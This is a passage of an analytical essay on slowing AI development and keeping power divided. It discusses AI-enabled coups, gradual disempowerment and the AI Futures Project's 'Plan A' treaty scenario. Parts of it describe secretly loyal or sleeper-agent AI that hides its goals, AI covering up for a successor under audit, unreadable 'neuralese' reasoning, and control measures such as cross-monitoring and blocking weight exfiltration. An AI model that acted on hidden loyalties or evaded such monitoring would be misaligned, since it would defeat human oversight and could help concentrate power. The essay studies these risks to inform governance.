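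The sceptics seem right that competition forces owners to give up decisions much more than profits. But their objection applies only to people who own something or hold office. A worker without shares loses influence whether AI or the shareholders end up controlling the company. The objection is therefore a good answer to the claim that humanity as a whole would lose power, but a much weaker answer to the claim that most people would.

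Another objection is that people will notice and fight back. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, complains that scenarios of this kind show society sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. He points out that people act on what they expect. Even a sound bank fails if its customers believe it is about to fail and withdraw their money. If people expect very powerful AI, they could likewise start mass movements or major conflict before the AI exists, a break that Jedlička calls a "social singularity".

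This makes a smooth, unnoticed decline less likely. But protest works through strikes, votes and the reluctance of soldiers to shoot, so it loses force as AI replaces workers and soldiers. The strikers who can impose a loss of 40 on the government today could impose only 2.5 later. A backlash therefore has to come early to do much good, but there is less evidence of the problem early on. Nobody has yet measured how much influence people are losing, though researchers have begun work on an index that would track it.

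### Taking over with few helpers

Forethought describes a faster danger, in which one person or a small group uses AI to seize control of a state. More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, but attempts are rare in mature democracies, partly because their soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions. A conspiracy that needs many people is also hard to keep secret. If each participant independently has a 1% chance of exposing the coup, a plot that needs 1,000 people has about a 1 in 23,000 chance of staying secret, while one that needs ten has about a 90% chance.

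AI could reduce the number of helpers through:

- **Open loyalty.** An army or government replaces people with AI that obeys its leader. In one of Forethought's scenarios, officials rush to deploy robots trained to follow both the law and the head of state, without clear guidance on what to do when the two conflict.
- **Secret loyalty.** The head of an AI company has its systems make the next generation secretly loyal to him. Each generation passes the loyalty on, and eventually some of these systems control weapons.
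- **Exclusive access.** A few executives or officials keep the best AI for themselves. It could hack the army's robots, design new weapons in secret, or plan a campaign to remove the checks on a president.

All of this requires AI that surpasses top human experts in fields such as strategy and hacking. Open and secret loyalties also require governments or armies to rely heavily on AI. They wouldn't have to automate everything, since coups have succeeded with only a few battalions when the rest of the army stayed out. Alignment wouldn't prevent a coup, because a well-aligned system might be aligned with the plotter.

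The evidence that AI could enable a coup is uneven. Researchers have built "sleeper agents", AI systems that hide their real goals until they can act on them. But in April 2025 Forethought wrote that the deception developers could then train into AI was basic and easy to discover, and thought it would be very difficult to hide a loyalty in a prominent system. Much of the rest of the case consists of invented scenarios, which show that a coup is conceivable but provide little evidence of how likely it is.

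Armies will also test AI carefully before giving it weapons, and methods for detecting hidden loyalties should improve. Forethought accepts both points but worries that a war scare could cut the testing short, and that the auditors' AI might be much weaker than the company's. Rival developers are a better protection, because if several have equally good AI, each can watch the others' systems. The danger is therefore greatest when one project is far ahead.

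Automating AI research could widen a small lead and would leave fewer colleagues able to object. Kokotajlo wishes AI companies would automate their own jobs last, and complains that they are doing the opposite.

A successful coup plotter gains nearly everything, whereas gradual disempowerment eventually leaves even presidents and executives with little real control. The two also need different remedies, since testing military robots for hidden loyalties doesn't stop companies from lawfully replacing their workers, and paying those workers an income doesn't prevent a coup.

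### Safeguards, and who could remove them

| Safeguard | What it mainly prevents | Who could later remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Several independent developers | One group having exclusive access to the best AI, or corrupting every system | A government that merges them, or a leader that outspends the others |
| Equal access for branches of government | A president whose AI outmatches that of courts and legislators | The president, by classifying the best systems |
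| AI that obeys the law | Illegal orders to AI soldiers and officials | Whoever can retrain the AI or rewrite the law |
| Independent audits | Secret loyalties | A company that refuses access, or a government that exempts it |
| Citizen dividends or ownership | Poverty and, with voting shares, some loss of influence | Legislators can cut dividends; taking shares requires confiscation |
| Lasting political rights | Legal exclusion of people the state no longer needs | A large enough majority, or a ruler who controls the army |

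Having several developers helps only if their systems are independent and prepared to resist one another. Suppose an army buys its robots from three independent companies, each with a 10% chance of having secretly made its robots loyal to the same plotter. If the plotter needs two of the three fleets, the chance of success is 2.8%, compared with 10% if a single company supplies everything. If one fleet is enough because the others stay out of the fight, the chance rises to 27%. The army would therefore have to prepare each fleet to resist the others. Forethought adds that the companies must not all use one developer's AI to design their robots, or a single corrupted system could compromise all three fleets. Market forces also work against this safeguard, because frontier AI is very expensive to develop but cheap to supply to each extra customer, which favours a few large firms.

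Equal access, as Forethought proposes it, would depend on the capability. Forethought would share AI for strategic planning widely, including with all political parties, but give hacking tools first to the people who secure critical systems. It would restrict AI for weapons design, with several government bodies overseeing it. A court with its own advanced AI could check thousands of government decisions for abuse instead of a handful. The obvious threat is that a president could claim national security requires keeping the best systems inside the executive branch.

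An AI that obeys the law has to decide what the law is. In a constitutional crisis, the president and the courts may each claim that the other is acting illegally. Some steps towards a coup, such as giving the next generation of AI a secret loyalty, may not be illegal. If a ruling party passes a law postponing elections, a law-abiding AI might help enforce it.

For these reasons, Forethought would also divide command of military AI. Many officers could each control a small group of machines, or large operations could require approval from several senior people, and perhaps a court could veto them. More speculatively, Forethought suggests banning fully autonomous weapons from firing on a country's own citizens and allowing only human soldiers to respond to a human uprising. These rules would deliberately keep some of the old dependence on people.

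To check a model for secret loyalties, auditors need access to its inner workings and training data, and ideally to the code its developers used. They also need good AI from another source, since a system with a secret loyalty might cover up for its successor. If there is only one leading developer, such AI may not exist.

Even in a democracy, a government can cut a dividend that voters like. Alaska has paid its residents a yearly share of its oil wealth since 1982. In 2016 the governor vetoed about half the money for the payment, and the state's highest court upheld the cut. The AI Futures Project's plan also relies on a citizens' dividend, which would keep people out of poverty but wouldn't give them more political leverage. Shares with voting rights would give citizens some say over the companies, as long as courts could still enforce property rights.

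Some people would go further and give every citizen a personal AI representative. This would help, but probably less than it seems, and citizens would still need a state that took their side. Someone who sues a large company today faces lawyers with human limits. If both sides used AI, the company could buy far more computing power. Its AI systems would also work together for a single client, while citizens' systems would serve millions of people who disagree.

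Forethought admits that a powerful leader might remove many of the safeguards it proposes, but thinks the safeguards would still reduce the risk. A government can't change its contract with an AI company unilaterally, though it could put heavy pressure on the company. Many potential plotters would act only if they had an easy opportunity. And as long as nobody knows who will be able to seize power, even powerful people have reason to support limits on everyone. That reason disappears once it becomes clear who is ahead, which is an argument for setting the rules early.

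### What delay does to power at home

Delay gives legislators time to write these rules and courts time to test them. It can also preserve people's bargaining power. Workers who want a permanent share in AI companies should ask for it while a strike still costs the government 40.

A halt in training new models wouldn't guarantee that power stays divided, because governments and companies could keep finding new uses for existing AI. If that AI could already do most office work, officials and workers would keep losing leverage during the halt. Limits on how fast states automate their armies and ministries may do more to keep power divided than limits on training. But limiting automation would be hard to defend in peacetime politics, since voters would see slower public services and higher costs.

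A badly designed delay could also create the concentration of power it was supposed to prevent. If a regulator licensed only two or three companies to work on advanced AI, those companies would have better systems than anyone else and legal protection from competitors. If a government declared an emergency to enforce the delay, it might gain powers to watch researchers, seize chips and move the remaining work to secret sites. Forethought warns that leaders may use a crisis to deploy AI under emergency powers with little oversight.

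Forethought accepts that a single national project could reduce racing and protect dangerous models from theft, but it would still avoid one unless other risks made it necessary. If a government built one anyway, courts and legislators should oversee it, ideally along with allied countries, and several organisations should sell access to its models.

One reader of *Pausing AI Is the Best Answer to Post-Alignment Problems* supports preparing for a pause but would emphasize avoiding concentration of power more than most supporters do. The reader would also hold off on pausing until AI can greatly speed up work on the remaining problems. Waiting is risky because AI that good at solving political problems might be about as good at planning a coup. An earlier pause gives up some of that help but leaves would-be plotters with weaker AI.

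Governments could reduce these dangers by applying the limits to their own projects, opening licences to newcomers and giving every emergency power an expiry date. But expiry dates don't help if the ruler controls those who decide whether to renew the powers. Germany's Enabling Act of 1933, which let Hitler's government make laws without parliament, was due to expire after four years. By 1937 the Nazis controlled parliament, which renewed it.

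### Lock-in and the power to correct mistakes

Dictators have always grown old, and their allies have sometimes turned on them. AI enforcers need not age or turn on their leader, so Forethought thinks the leader of an AI-enabled coup might stay in power indefinitely and have AI pursue his goals far into the future.

Well-meant rules can also become harmful. A constitution that permanently divided the income from AI among everyone alive when it took effect would protect those people from a greedy government, but two generations later, most of the population might depend on the generosity of a few heirs. A permanent rule that AI systems have no moral standing, or that they have the same rights as people, could be just as bad if later evidence showed it was wrong.

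Whoever can correct a rule can abuse that power, as can whoever is able to correct a corrigible AI, but a country can at least divide the power to change its rules. It should be very hard for a president to cancel elections or take command of the whole army, so the rules against this belong in a constitution that he can't amend alone. The size of a dividend and the list of banned uses of AI should come up for review every few years. Powers to watch or detain people should lapse unless an independent body renews them. This protects the public's means of changing its mind and leaves most decisions open to revision.

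Keeping power divided also requires physical safeguards. Forethought suggests remote off-switches for autonomous weapons that don't depend on the AI's own judgement. Different groups could hold the switches for different fleets. Governments could also keep enough trained people to run courts, elections and basic services without AI, much as hospitals keep backup generators.

The hardest mistakes to correct would be those that AI had persuaded people to like. Kokotajlo fears that a slight bias in popular chatbots could swing elections without anyone detecting it. People who got their news, entertainment and advice from such systems might approve a bad arrangement every time it came up for review. Publishing the values that developers train into their systems would help outsiders find the bias, and competing systems would let people compare one system's answers with another's. Neither would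 help much if all the developers made the same mistake.

Human officials are slower than AIs, so keeping them in armies and ministries slows decisions. An army that waits for several officers to approve an attack might lose to one that doesn't. A government may therefore be unwilling to keep these human checks while its rivals automate. It could more safely keep some of them if its rivals agreed to limit their own automated forces too.

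## Can a slowdown and a lasting balance be built together?

Most proposals aim either to slow AI down or to divide power over it, and a measure that helps with one goal can make the other harder. The most detailed attempt to do both is *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in July 2026. The group's earlier year-by-year scenario, *AI 2027*, was a forecast that ended in human extinction or a permanent concentration of power. Plan A has the same format, but the group calls it "a recommendation, not a prediction". In it, a deal delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

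The Plan A scenario assumes that American leaders make wise choices. China and everyone else are supposed to behave realistically, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The post's author wrote a little of the scenario but speaks only for himself. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that he and his co-authors give something like Plan A a 5% to 20% chance of happening.

### Finding the chips, then stopping

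In one scenario, AI becomes the main issue in the 2028 election, and an American president then offers China joint regulation. Neither government trusts the other, so they first establish where the world's AI chips are. They order the few companies that make them to sell only to licensed buyers, and they trace older chips through sales records. The AI Futures Project estimates that this would find 98.5% of existing chips. Owners then move the chips to licensed data centres, where auditors from the other country can check how they are used. According to Astral Codex Ten, the monitoring equipment would probably take one or two years to develop. Kokotajlo puts the initial cost in the single-digit billions of dollars, plus 0.1% to 1% of the price of each new data centre.

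Declaring compute makes it possible to enforce a slowdown, though it doesn't slow anything by itself. It also helps the balance between states, because a government that can see its rival's strength has less reason to assume the worst.

The missing 1.5% of chips limits how long the delay can safely last. One branch of the scenario follows a secret Chinese project with computing power equal to about 500,000 H100s. At the start of 2029, the world has the equivalent of about 200 million H100s and uses half for AI research, so the secret project has about 0.5% of the world's research compute. The authors think it would need more than a decade to reach superintelligence.

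Once the chips are declared, both countries stop all new training runs while they negotiate. They would probably do this by checking that chips only run existing models, according to hardlyworking1 in *Executive summary*. The halt is the most direct delay in the plan, but it does little for the balance of power because it keeps the United States in the lead.

### Research in public

Training resumes under a rule called total research transparency. As *total research transparency would be nice* describes it, everyone can see whatever an AI researcher can see. Companies publish the logs of their training data centres, so anyone can see how they designed and trained each model. Model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, stay secret, and customers' conversations are supposed to stay private. Each country regulates its own companies, but a "Consortium" of governments decides which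 methods are too dangerous to use and raises the permitted level of capability step by step.

Publishing discoveries is meant to weaken the incentive to race for them, and it also helps regulators and rival companies notice dangerous work. But one reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement objected that being first would still bring an advantage. Another reader replied that one of the plan's authors had since conceded the point and said that most of the slowdown in algorithmic progress would have to come from regulation.

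Regulators might struggle with this. A third reader imagines an Indian company that publishes a vague paper about a method that makes its AI more pleasant to use and also seems to make it smarter. The American regulator has 200 staff, who are also handling complaints that a European AI is biased against minorities and that an offshore data centre is harming fish. By the time presidents discuss the method, everyone has copied it. This reader doubts that such a system could slow progress in algorithms by more than half. Even slowing it by half would matter a great deal. If algorithms would otherwise become three times more efficient each year, the gain over ten years would be 243-fold instead of about 59,000-fold.

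Transparency does more for the balance of power. Kokotajlo compares it to the list of ingredients on food, because it would let outsiders check whether a company or a president had trained AI systems to favour them. Transparency also helps other companies and countries catch up, which the authors want. Before the deal, the United States has 80% of the world's AI compute, China has 8% and everyone else has 12%. By 2040, the United States has 35%, China has 20% and everyone else has 45%. Catching up does not lengthen the delay, and it increases the number of parties who could break the deal.

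### Growth with a limit

In the mid-2030s the Consortium stops raising the cap on AI capability, leaving it at about the level of the best human experts. The economy keeps growing because factories produce more chips and robots. World output is already growing by about 85% a year in 2032 and 2033, and governments later limit growth to one doubling a year by selling tradable permits for compute and robots. The revenue pays for a citizens' dividend, worth $25,000 per person in 2033 and $1.6 million in 2035 after adjusting for falling prices. By 2036 or 2037 only 8% of Americans have jobs.

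This limit is mainly meant to preserve the balance of power. Astral Codex Ten gives the example of an American economy growing by 150% a year and a Chinese one growing by 100%. After ten years the American economy would have grown about nine times as much. The participating countries therefore confine the fastest growth to special economic zones that all of them can monitor.

Stopping at expert level delays superintelligence, and researchers use the time to work on alignment. At first they don't trust their AI systems, so systems from different companies monitor one another, human and AI testers try to defeat the safeguards, and the data centres' outside connections are so slow that copying a model out would take decades. Once researchers have systems that seem honest, they put billions of copies to work on alignment methods that would also be reliable for superintelligence. Kokotajlo says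 some people at MIRI expect the plan to fail before then, because they think officials will approve systems that only look aligned. If the research doesn't succeed, the plan allows the pause to continue indefinitely.

### Mutual destruction and the handover

All this growth would make a renewed race more dangerous, so the plan is designed to make the growth reversible. Under mutually assured compute destruction (MACD), each country puts its new data centres where its rival can destroy them. The United States builds in Mongolia, and China builds in Canada. The chips also stop working unless they receive regular encrypted messages from the rival. If either country discovers that the other has cheated, it can stop sending the messages and destroy the other's new data centres.

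Each country also keeps in "cold storage", safe from attack, about as much compute as it had before the deal. Destroying the rest would therefore return both countries to roughly where they started. MACD relies on threats, as MAIM does, but the countries agree beforehand on what they may attack and put those targets where they can be destroyed without killing anyone. MACD supports the delay by punishing countries that cheat, and the balance by keeping each country's new compute where its rival can destroy it.

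In Plan A, governments hand what Astral Codex Ten calls the "sovereignty layer" to AI systems around 2040, if researchers have become very confident that those systems are aligned. Elected and unelected leaders still make policy, but an AI system controls the nuclear weapons and refuses to launch them for someone attempting a coup. The balance then no longer depends on leaders' willingness to carry out threats. These systems would do much the same job as Matolcsi's peacekeepers, though Matolcsi would then wait about a century before making AI more capable. In Plan A, an intelligence explosion follows soon after the handover, partly to keep the story moving. Astral Codex Ten would accept waiting until 2100 if the AI systems advised it.

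The handover is the least reversible step in a plan otherwise designed to keep options open. Postponing it is also risky, because the deal could collapse in the meantime. If the chance of collapse were 3% each year, it would be 26% over ten years and 46% over 20. Kokotajlo thinks there is about a 15% chance of total catastrophe even if governments carry out Plan A.

### Dry tinder

The plan's most serious weakness may be the compute it allows to build up. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* compares the plan to a city that stops a fire at its gates and then fills its streets with flammable wooden structures for studying the fire. If the fire still gets in, it will spread much faster than it would have before. This buildup of compute is an overhang, and the AI Futures Project's own figures show how large it could become.

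Compute grows about fivefold a year from 2030 to 2033, reaching roughly 100 times its 2030 level, and by 2040 it reaches about 10,000 times that level. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold rise in compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. The explosion would therefore be about 25 (5²) times faster in 2033 than in 2030, and about 625 (5⁴) times faster in 2040. If it would have taken a year in 2030, it would take about two weeks in 2033 and about 14 hours in 2040.

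The next table also shows a less extreme assumption, in which each tenfold rise only doubles the speed.

| Year | Compute compared with 2030 | Length of explosion if each tenfold rise makes it 5 times faster | If each makes it 2 times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 1 | 1 year | 1 year |
| 2033 | 100 times | 15 days | 3 months |
| 2040 | 10,000 times | 14 hours | 23 days |

The 14-hour figure is hard to take literally, since some experiments take time however many chips are available. But even 23 days would give governments very little time to notice an explosion, agree on what was happening and respond.

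Unused methods build up as well. Companies publish their discoveries even when the Consortium bans their use, so a government that broke the deal could adopt all the banned methods at once. Inspectors would also have to become much more thorough. One reader of the announcement cites the plan's goal of being 99.99% sure that it has verified 99.9% of compute. By 2040, the remaining 0.1% would be ten times the world's total compute in 2030.

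Forethought sees two dangers in a deal to slow AI development. A single secret project might reach superintelligence within a week, which gives everyone a reason to cheat before somebody else does. If the deal collapsed openly, the race that followed would be faster and more dangerous than if nobody had slowed down.

How much the chance of collapse matters depends on the risk of extinction without a deal. Suppose that risk is 10%, and that the deal cuts it to 2% if it holds but raises it to 40% if it collapses. The deal then reduces the risk overall only if its chance of collapsing is below about 21%. Someone more pessimistic might put the three risks at 60%, 5% and 80%, in which case the deal reduces the risk as long as its chance of collapsing is below about 73%. So people who think an ordinary intelligence explosion would probably kill everyone have much less reason to reject a deal because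 it might collapse.

### Would anyone retaliate?

Plan A relies on MACD to prevent an intelligence explosion. For this to work, the victim of cheating must discover it within days and destroy the cheater's compute before the explosion is over. Forethought points out that a cheater could first copy its best model elsewhere, secretly disable the shutdown mechanism in its chips, or fly in troops to defend its data centres. To counter such moves, the rules could ban the United States from keeping forces anywhere near Mongolia and make AI systems everywhere refuse to look for flaws in the inspection equipment. A third power would complicate enforcement. If only China could reach some of Europe's data centres, the United States would depend on China to destroy them, and China and Europe could cheat together.

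A victim able to retaliate might still choose not to. Nuclear deterrence works because a country considering a first strike expects to be struck in return. Under MACD, that same fear discourages the victim from retaliating against a cheater. If the United States cheats and China destroys the American data centres, the United States will destroy China's. Each would also have to destroy the other's chip factories and robots, or the cheater could quickly rebuild. Since most of the economy would depend on this infrastructure by then, China would be choosing a certain economic disaster over an uncertain danger if it retaliated.

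Suppose China would lose 50 points by retaliating and 100 points if AI or the United States took over. If retaliation removed the danger completely, China should retaliate when it thinks the chance of a takeover is above 50%. But if the United States had already copied its model, so that retaliation removed only half the danger, retaliating could never leave China better off.

Retaliation would also put China further behind. In 2040 it has more than half as much compute as the United States, but with only the cold storage left, it would have a tenth as much. China would retaliate only if it cared far more about losing control of AI than about losing to the United States. Its leaders might feel that way when they sign the deal but not ten years later. The same is true of American leaders if China cheats.

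Forethought suggests letting very reliable AI systems retaliate automatically. That would make the threat believable, but a system that acted on a false alarm would wreck both economies. If the chance of that were 1% each year, it would be nearly 10% over ten years.

### More chips or better methods?

Plan A holds back software and lets hardware grow. Forethought leans towards the opposite, at least at first. Under that approach, governments would ban new AI data centres and chip factories and let companies improve their methods slowly.

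| | Hold back software, grow hardware | Hold back hardware, improve software |
|---|---|---|
| Main advantage | Models can keep reasoning in text that people can read | Far less unused compute if the deal collapses |
| Main danger | A very fast explosion | New methods leak to secret projects |
| Changing course later | Requires destroying valuable data centres and factories | Requires building more chips, which takes time |

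Today's AI systems work through hard problems partly by writing out their reasoning in ordinary language, which makes complicated plots harder to hide. Researchers call one possible alternative "neuralese", in which a model feeds streams of numbers that people can't read back into itself. Kokotajlo suggests that neuralese might be about five times more efficient. Developers with plenty of chips can do without it.

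This argument justifies only a small part of the growth. A fivefold increase in compute would offset a fivefold loss of efficiency, and a one-year explosion would still take about four months. Plan A also uses extra compute to make AI more capable and the world richer, but safety alone does not seem to require 10,000 times as much.

The risk of hidden projects is a better argument for letting hardware grow. A secret stock of 100,000 chips matters less as everyone else's stock grows, whereas algorithms are easy to steal or copy. A co-author of the plan made this point to a reader who wanted to dismantle the whole chip industry. The reader replied that chips tend to fail after about five years, and that a secret project would find it much harder to conquer the world if there were no large robot economy to take over. Forethought also proposes tailoring new methods to the legal projects' chips,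 so that the methods run badly on other chips.

Starting with software is easier to reverse than starting with hardware. If models began to reason in ways that nobody could check, governments could allow more chips. If governments started with hardware and found that MACD didn't work, they would have to persuade companies and voters to destroy some of the most valuable property in the world. Forethought isn't sure which approach is safer, which is a reason to start with the one that is easier to reverse.

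### Who settles disputes, and would China sign?

The critique *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* argues that the plan explains how countries could destroy each other's data centres but not how they would settle disputes. In the scenario, a Chinese company finds a way for AI systems to keep learning after release. American regulators think this is too dangerous, but Chinese regulators disagree. The American president and Xi Jinping shout, bargain and threaten until both agree to a ban. The critic says international agreements are supposed to settle such disputes through rules instead, as the World Trade Organization tries to do for trade. Without such rules, governments would hesitate to expose their economies to a rival.

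One of the plan's authors replied that they had debated how much structure to include and would welcome a better procedure, and added that even bargaining case by case, with the research in public view, would improve on what exists now. That is a fair point if the alternative is an unregulated race, but it doesn't fully answer the critic, because a failed negotiation would do more damage under MACD. The critic adds that MACD, like MAIM, lacks a trigger as clear as a missile launch. A government might also use the threat for reasons unrelated to AI safety, for example if its economy depended less on chips than its rival's.

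The same critic doubts that China would want the deal. The authors expect China to sign because it is losing the race and would prefer an enforced tie. The critic puts the American lead in AI models at perhaps eight months and isn't sure whether it will grow or shrink. China is ahead in batteries, industrial robots, electricity production and much else, so its leaders may not think they need the deal. The author replied that whichever country is behind has more reason to want a deal, so if China caught up, the United States would want one more. This works if both governments agree about who is behind, but if each expects to win, neither has much reason to sign.

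A reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement argued that a deal could benefit China while weakening Xi and the officials around him. Another reader replied that losing to the United States would be worse for these leaders, but thought they don't yet take superintelligence seriously. If so, the first task is to convince them of the danger.

### Surveillance and the American lead

Verification could also give governments a view of nearly everything people do with AI. Under the plan, inspectors attach devices to data-centre cables, which would make it technically easy to read the data passing through them. The plan allows services that keep no record of their customers' conversations, but it limits their computing power. According to *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, services that guarantee consumers this privacy may use computing power equal to 100,000 H100s worldwide. Services with a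 weaker, probabilistic guarantee may use the equivalent of 100 million, and those with no guarantee may use 100 billion. If all three reached their limits, about 99.9% of the computing power would come with no guarantee. The plan also bans new advanced open-weight models, which people can download and run on their own machines.

One of the plan's authors replied that surveillance would be worse in an AI race, because fewer companies would control the best systems and the public would know less about them. The author also said the plan would still work reasonably well if it dropped the ban on open-weight models and allowed much more private use. When another reader warned that terrorists might then engineer pandemics, the author agreed that they probably would eventually, but hoped that better defences would prevent the worst. That is a large risk to accept for privacy. Allowing more private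 use on monitored sites seems a better concession, though MACD does nothing to make a government keep its promise not to look at that use.

The last objection is that the plan gives away the American lead. China gains compute and can read everyone's research. If the deal collapsed and nobody carried out MACD, China would be much better placed to win the race than it is now. Even if both sides carried it out, China would keep what it had learned about algorithms and chipmaking. Forethought thinks a decisive Chinese victory would probably lead to a global dictatorship, but it thinks the plan lowers the risk of an AI takeover by much more than it raises the risk of that outcome.

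The plan deliberately lets others catch up because it is meant to prevent a monopoly on AI, no matter who would hold it. The chance to catch up is also much of what the United States can offer China. If a deal froze China at a tenth of American compute, China would have far less reason to sign.

### Faults that any long slowdown would share

If the United States and China signed the same treaty but stopped making AI chips, they would avoid the 10,000-fold rise in compute and most of the economic disaster that makes threats of retaliation hard to believe. Both faults come from Plan A's decision to let hardware grow. The strict limits on private AI use are also part of this design, though Plan A seems to leave room to loosen them.

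The other problems would remain. A government that was ahead, or thought it was, would still have to want the deal. Regulators would still disagree about which methods were dangerous, and researchers would still think of banned methods. Inspectors would still need some view of how people used existing AI systems, since these can help with research. Compute can also build up during a plain halt. One reader pointed out that the AI Futures Project's shutdown scenario lets chip factories expand and chip research continue, so the explosion after a long halt could be much faster than one today.

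The lack of a dispute procedure may be the easiest fault to repair, because chips that need regular messages from a rival allow penalties much smaller than destruction. A treaty could let China withhold the messages from a twentieth of American chips for a week while an outside panel examined a suspicious training run. China would be far more willing to do that than to lose most of its own economy, and the United States would know it. But such a penalty would be useless against an intelligence explosion that took two weeks. If compute had grown only tenfold since 2030, an explosion that would have taken a year with 2030 compute would take about ten weeks, which might leave time for a warning, a small penalty and a larger one.

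## When should one strategy come before the other?

Governments may not have enough time or political support to pursue delay and a stable new equilibrium at once. If they have to start with one, the choice depends heavily on what would happen if that first attempt failed.

Suppose a slowdown has a 0.4 chance of holding. If it holds, governments have a 0.7 chance of reaching a good settlement, meaning a stable and decent division of power. Going straight for a settlement succeeds with probability 0.4. If a collapsed slowdown still leaves a 0.3 chance of a good settlement, the overall chance from delaying first is

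0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.46,

which beats 0.40. If a collapse leaves only a 0.15 chance, delaying first gives 0.37 and going straight for a settlement is better. The two are equal when a collapse leaves a chance of 0.2. All these numbers are illustrative, as are those in the next table.

| Chance that the slowdown holds | Delay first, if a collapse leaves 0.15 | Delay first, if a collapse leaves 0.3 | Settlement first |
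|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.26 | 0.38 | 0.40 |
| 0.4 | 0.37 | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| 0.6 | 0.48 | 0.54 | 0.40 |

In both cases, a slowdown is a bad first step if it is very fragile and a good one if it is fairly sturdy. Between about 0.25 and 0.45, whether to start with a slowdown depends on how bad a collapse would be.

Real slowdowns may well fall in that range. Lifland thinks an international deal to slow or pause AI has a 35–40% chance of dissolving or becoming badly impaired within five years, though he is very unsure of this. If the yearly risk stayed constant, the deal would have a 36–42% chance of lasting ten years without either happening. Overhang would make a collapse worse, and so would the mistrust left by discovered cheating. A government that delays first should therefore spend the time on things that would still be useful if the delay ended early, such as alignment research and training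 inspectors.

### Conditions that change the order

Convergence Analysis compares three broad strategies. Under cooperative development, several companies and countries keep building AI while governments regulate them and developers use trustworthy systems for defence. Under strategic advantage, one country or a small alliance tries to build aligned AI first and uses its lead to control the dangers. A global moratorium slows or stops development until researchers know how to continue safely. The moratorium is a delay strategy. Cooperative development leads towards a balance of several powers, and strategic advantage leads towards a unipolar world.

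Convergence Analysis bases its recommendations mainly on the difficulty of alignment and the time left before transformative AI. It counts alignment as easy if today's methods would be enough, moderate if methods that are still experimental would work, and very hard if it requires fundamentally new ideas or is impossible. In rough form, it recommends:

| Alignment | Under 5 years left | 5 to 20 years left | Over 20 years left |
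|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Strategic advantage, or a moratorium if very little time is left | Cooperative development | Cooperative development |
| Moderate | Strategic advantage, or a moratorium if very little time is left | Strategic advantage or cooperative development | Cooperative development |
| Very hard | Moratorium | Moratorium, at least if under ten years are left | Cooperative development |

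Cooperative development needs time because governments take years to build defences and working relationships with rivals. Strategic advantage suits a world where time is short and alignment is possible but takes more discipline than competing companies would show. If alignment is close to impossible, it doesn't matter who builds transformative AI first.

One reason for the recommendation when alignment is very hard and more than 20 years remain is that slow technical progress would provide much of the delay that a moratorium would otherwise have to enforce. Campaigning for a ban that early could also use up political support before the dangerous period begins.

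The speed of takeoff, meaning how quickly AI goes from modest to overwhelming abilities, also matters. A fast takeoff helps whoever is ahead and is harder for regulators to keep up with, which counts against cooperative development. A fast takeoff also makes a moratorium more necessary but leaves less time to agree on one. Convergence Analysis suggests that governments could negotiate a moratorium in advance that would start automatically when a trigger is met, such as AI being able to fully replace human scientists.

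If attack is much easier than defence, sharing powerful AI widely is dangerous. A permanent advantage for attackers favours a moratorium, while a temporary one could favour a single careful project that builds defences before others catch up.

Willingness to cooperate is harder to judge, because two governments can fear the same disaster and still disagree about who should be ahead. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, argues that the concessions most attractive to China, such as access to algorithms and time to catch up, are the ones Washington is least likely to accept. A halt lasting decades would have to settle where each country ends up, whereas a short halt might let the two governments postpone that bargain.

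One reader of the comparison objected that strategic advantage makes sense only if alignment is very probably easy, you are confident of winning, and you are confident that your victory would be better than your rival's. If each condition independently has an 80% chance of being true, the chance that all three are true is only about 50%. Convergence Analysis replied that the risks of strategic advantage are very large, but that the other two strategies also have enormous drawbacks.

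In its table, Convergence Analysis assumes that all three strategies are feasible and that the reader starts out indifferent between them. It thinks that in practice a moratorium would be the hardest to bring about and cooperative development the easiest. A government could therefore agree with every entry in the table and still not attempt a moratorium. Convergence Analysis also warns that a failed moratorium could be much worse than none if it mainly slowed the most careful developers.

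"Delay or a Stable New Equilibrium" leans towards cooperative development when the choice is unclear, because a government can switch to another strategy later. This is sensible as long as the other options stay open. If efficient methods and powerful chips spread widely in the meantime, a moratorium may no longer be possible by the time the evidence supports one.

### MIRI's four scenarios

Barnett and Scher rate four scenarios on the four dangers they want to prevent. In the "US National Project", the American government races to control AI worldwide. "Light-Touch" resembles today's world of private development with little regulation, and "Threat of Sabotage" resembles MAIM.

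| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Bad lock-in | Main drawbacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium | Hard to implement; "not a complete strategy"; slow benefits |
| US National Project | High | Low | High | High | Arms race; breaks international norms |
| Light-Touch | High | High | Medium | Medium | Companies race; dangerous AI spreads; few controls |
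| Threat of Sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium | Doubtful stability; escalation |

These ratings are judgements based on Barnett and Scher's own analysis, and Convergence Analysis's recommendations are judgements too. Nobody has measured how much a national project would raise the risk of war, for instance. The ratings also seem to describe each scenario once it exists. A halt is hard to implement, but this doesn't appear to count against it in the four risk columns.

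Barnett and Scher admit that a halt is "not a complete strategy." Even a halt that works perfectly leaves governments to decide how development should resume and who will have power when it does. They can still put the halt first because, if they are right about loss of control, a settlement reached without one would probably not last long enough to matter.

Barnett and Scher seem to disagree with Convergence Analysis, which calls cooperative development the natural default. But they expect superintelligence in the 2020s or 2030s and think alignment is very hard, and on those assumptions Convergence Analysis would usually recommend a moratorium too. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how hard alignment is. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a review of the AI Futures Project's scenario, adds that the pace of AI development should change as evidence about this improves.

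### The AI Futures Project's five plans

The AI Futures Project set out four alternatives to Plan A. Plan S is to shut down frontier development. Plan B is to sabotage China's AI projects and use the resulting lead for safety work. In Plan C, the leading company uses part of its existing lead for safety, and in a variant, C+, domestic regulation slows American companies. In Plan D, companies race at nearly full speed.

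*What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026) gives Lifland's estimates, shown below, of how each plan would turn out if the United States attempted it from early 2029. The last column shows the range of odds that five of the authors gave for each plan happening.

| Plan | Time from AI that automates coding to AI that could take over | Chance of avoiding a takeover by misaligned AI | Chance of a great future | Chance that it happens |
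|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: verified slowdown | About 6 years | 72% | 42% | 3–15% |
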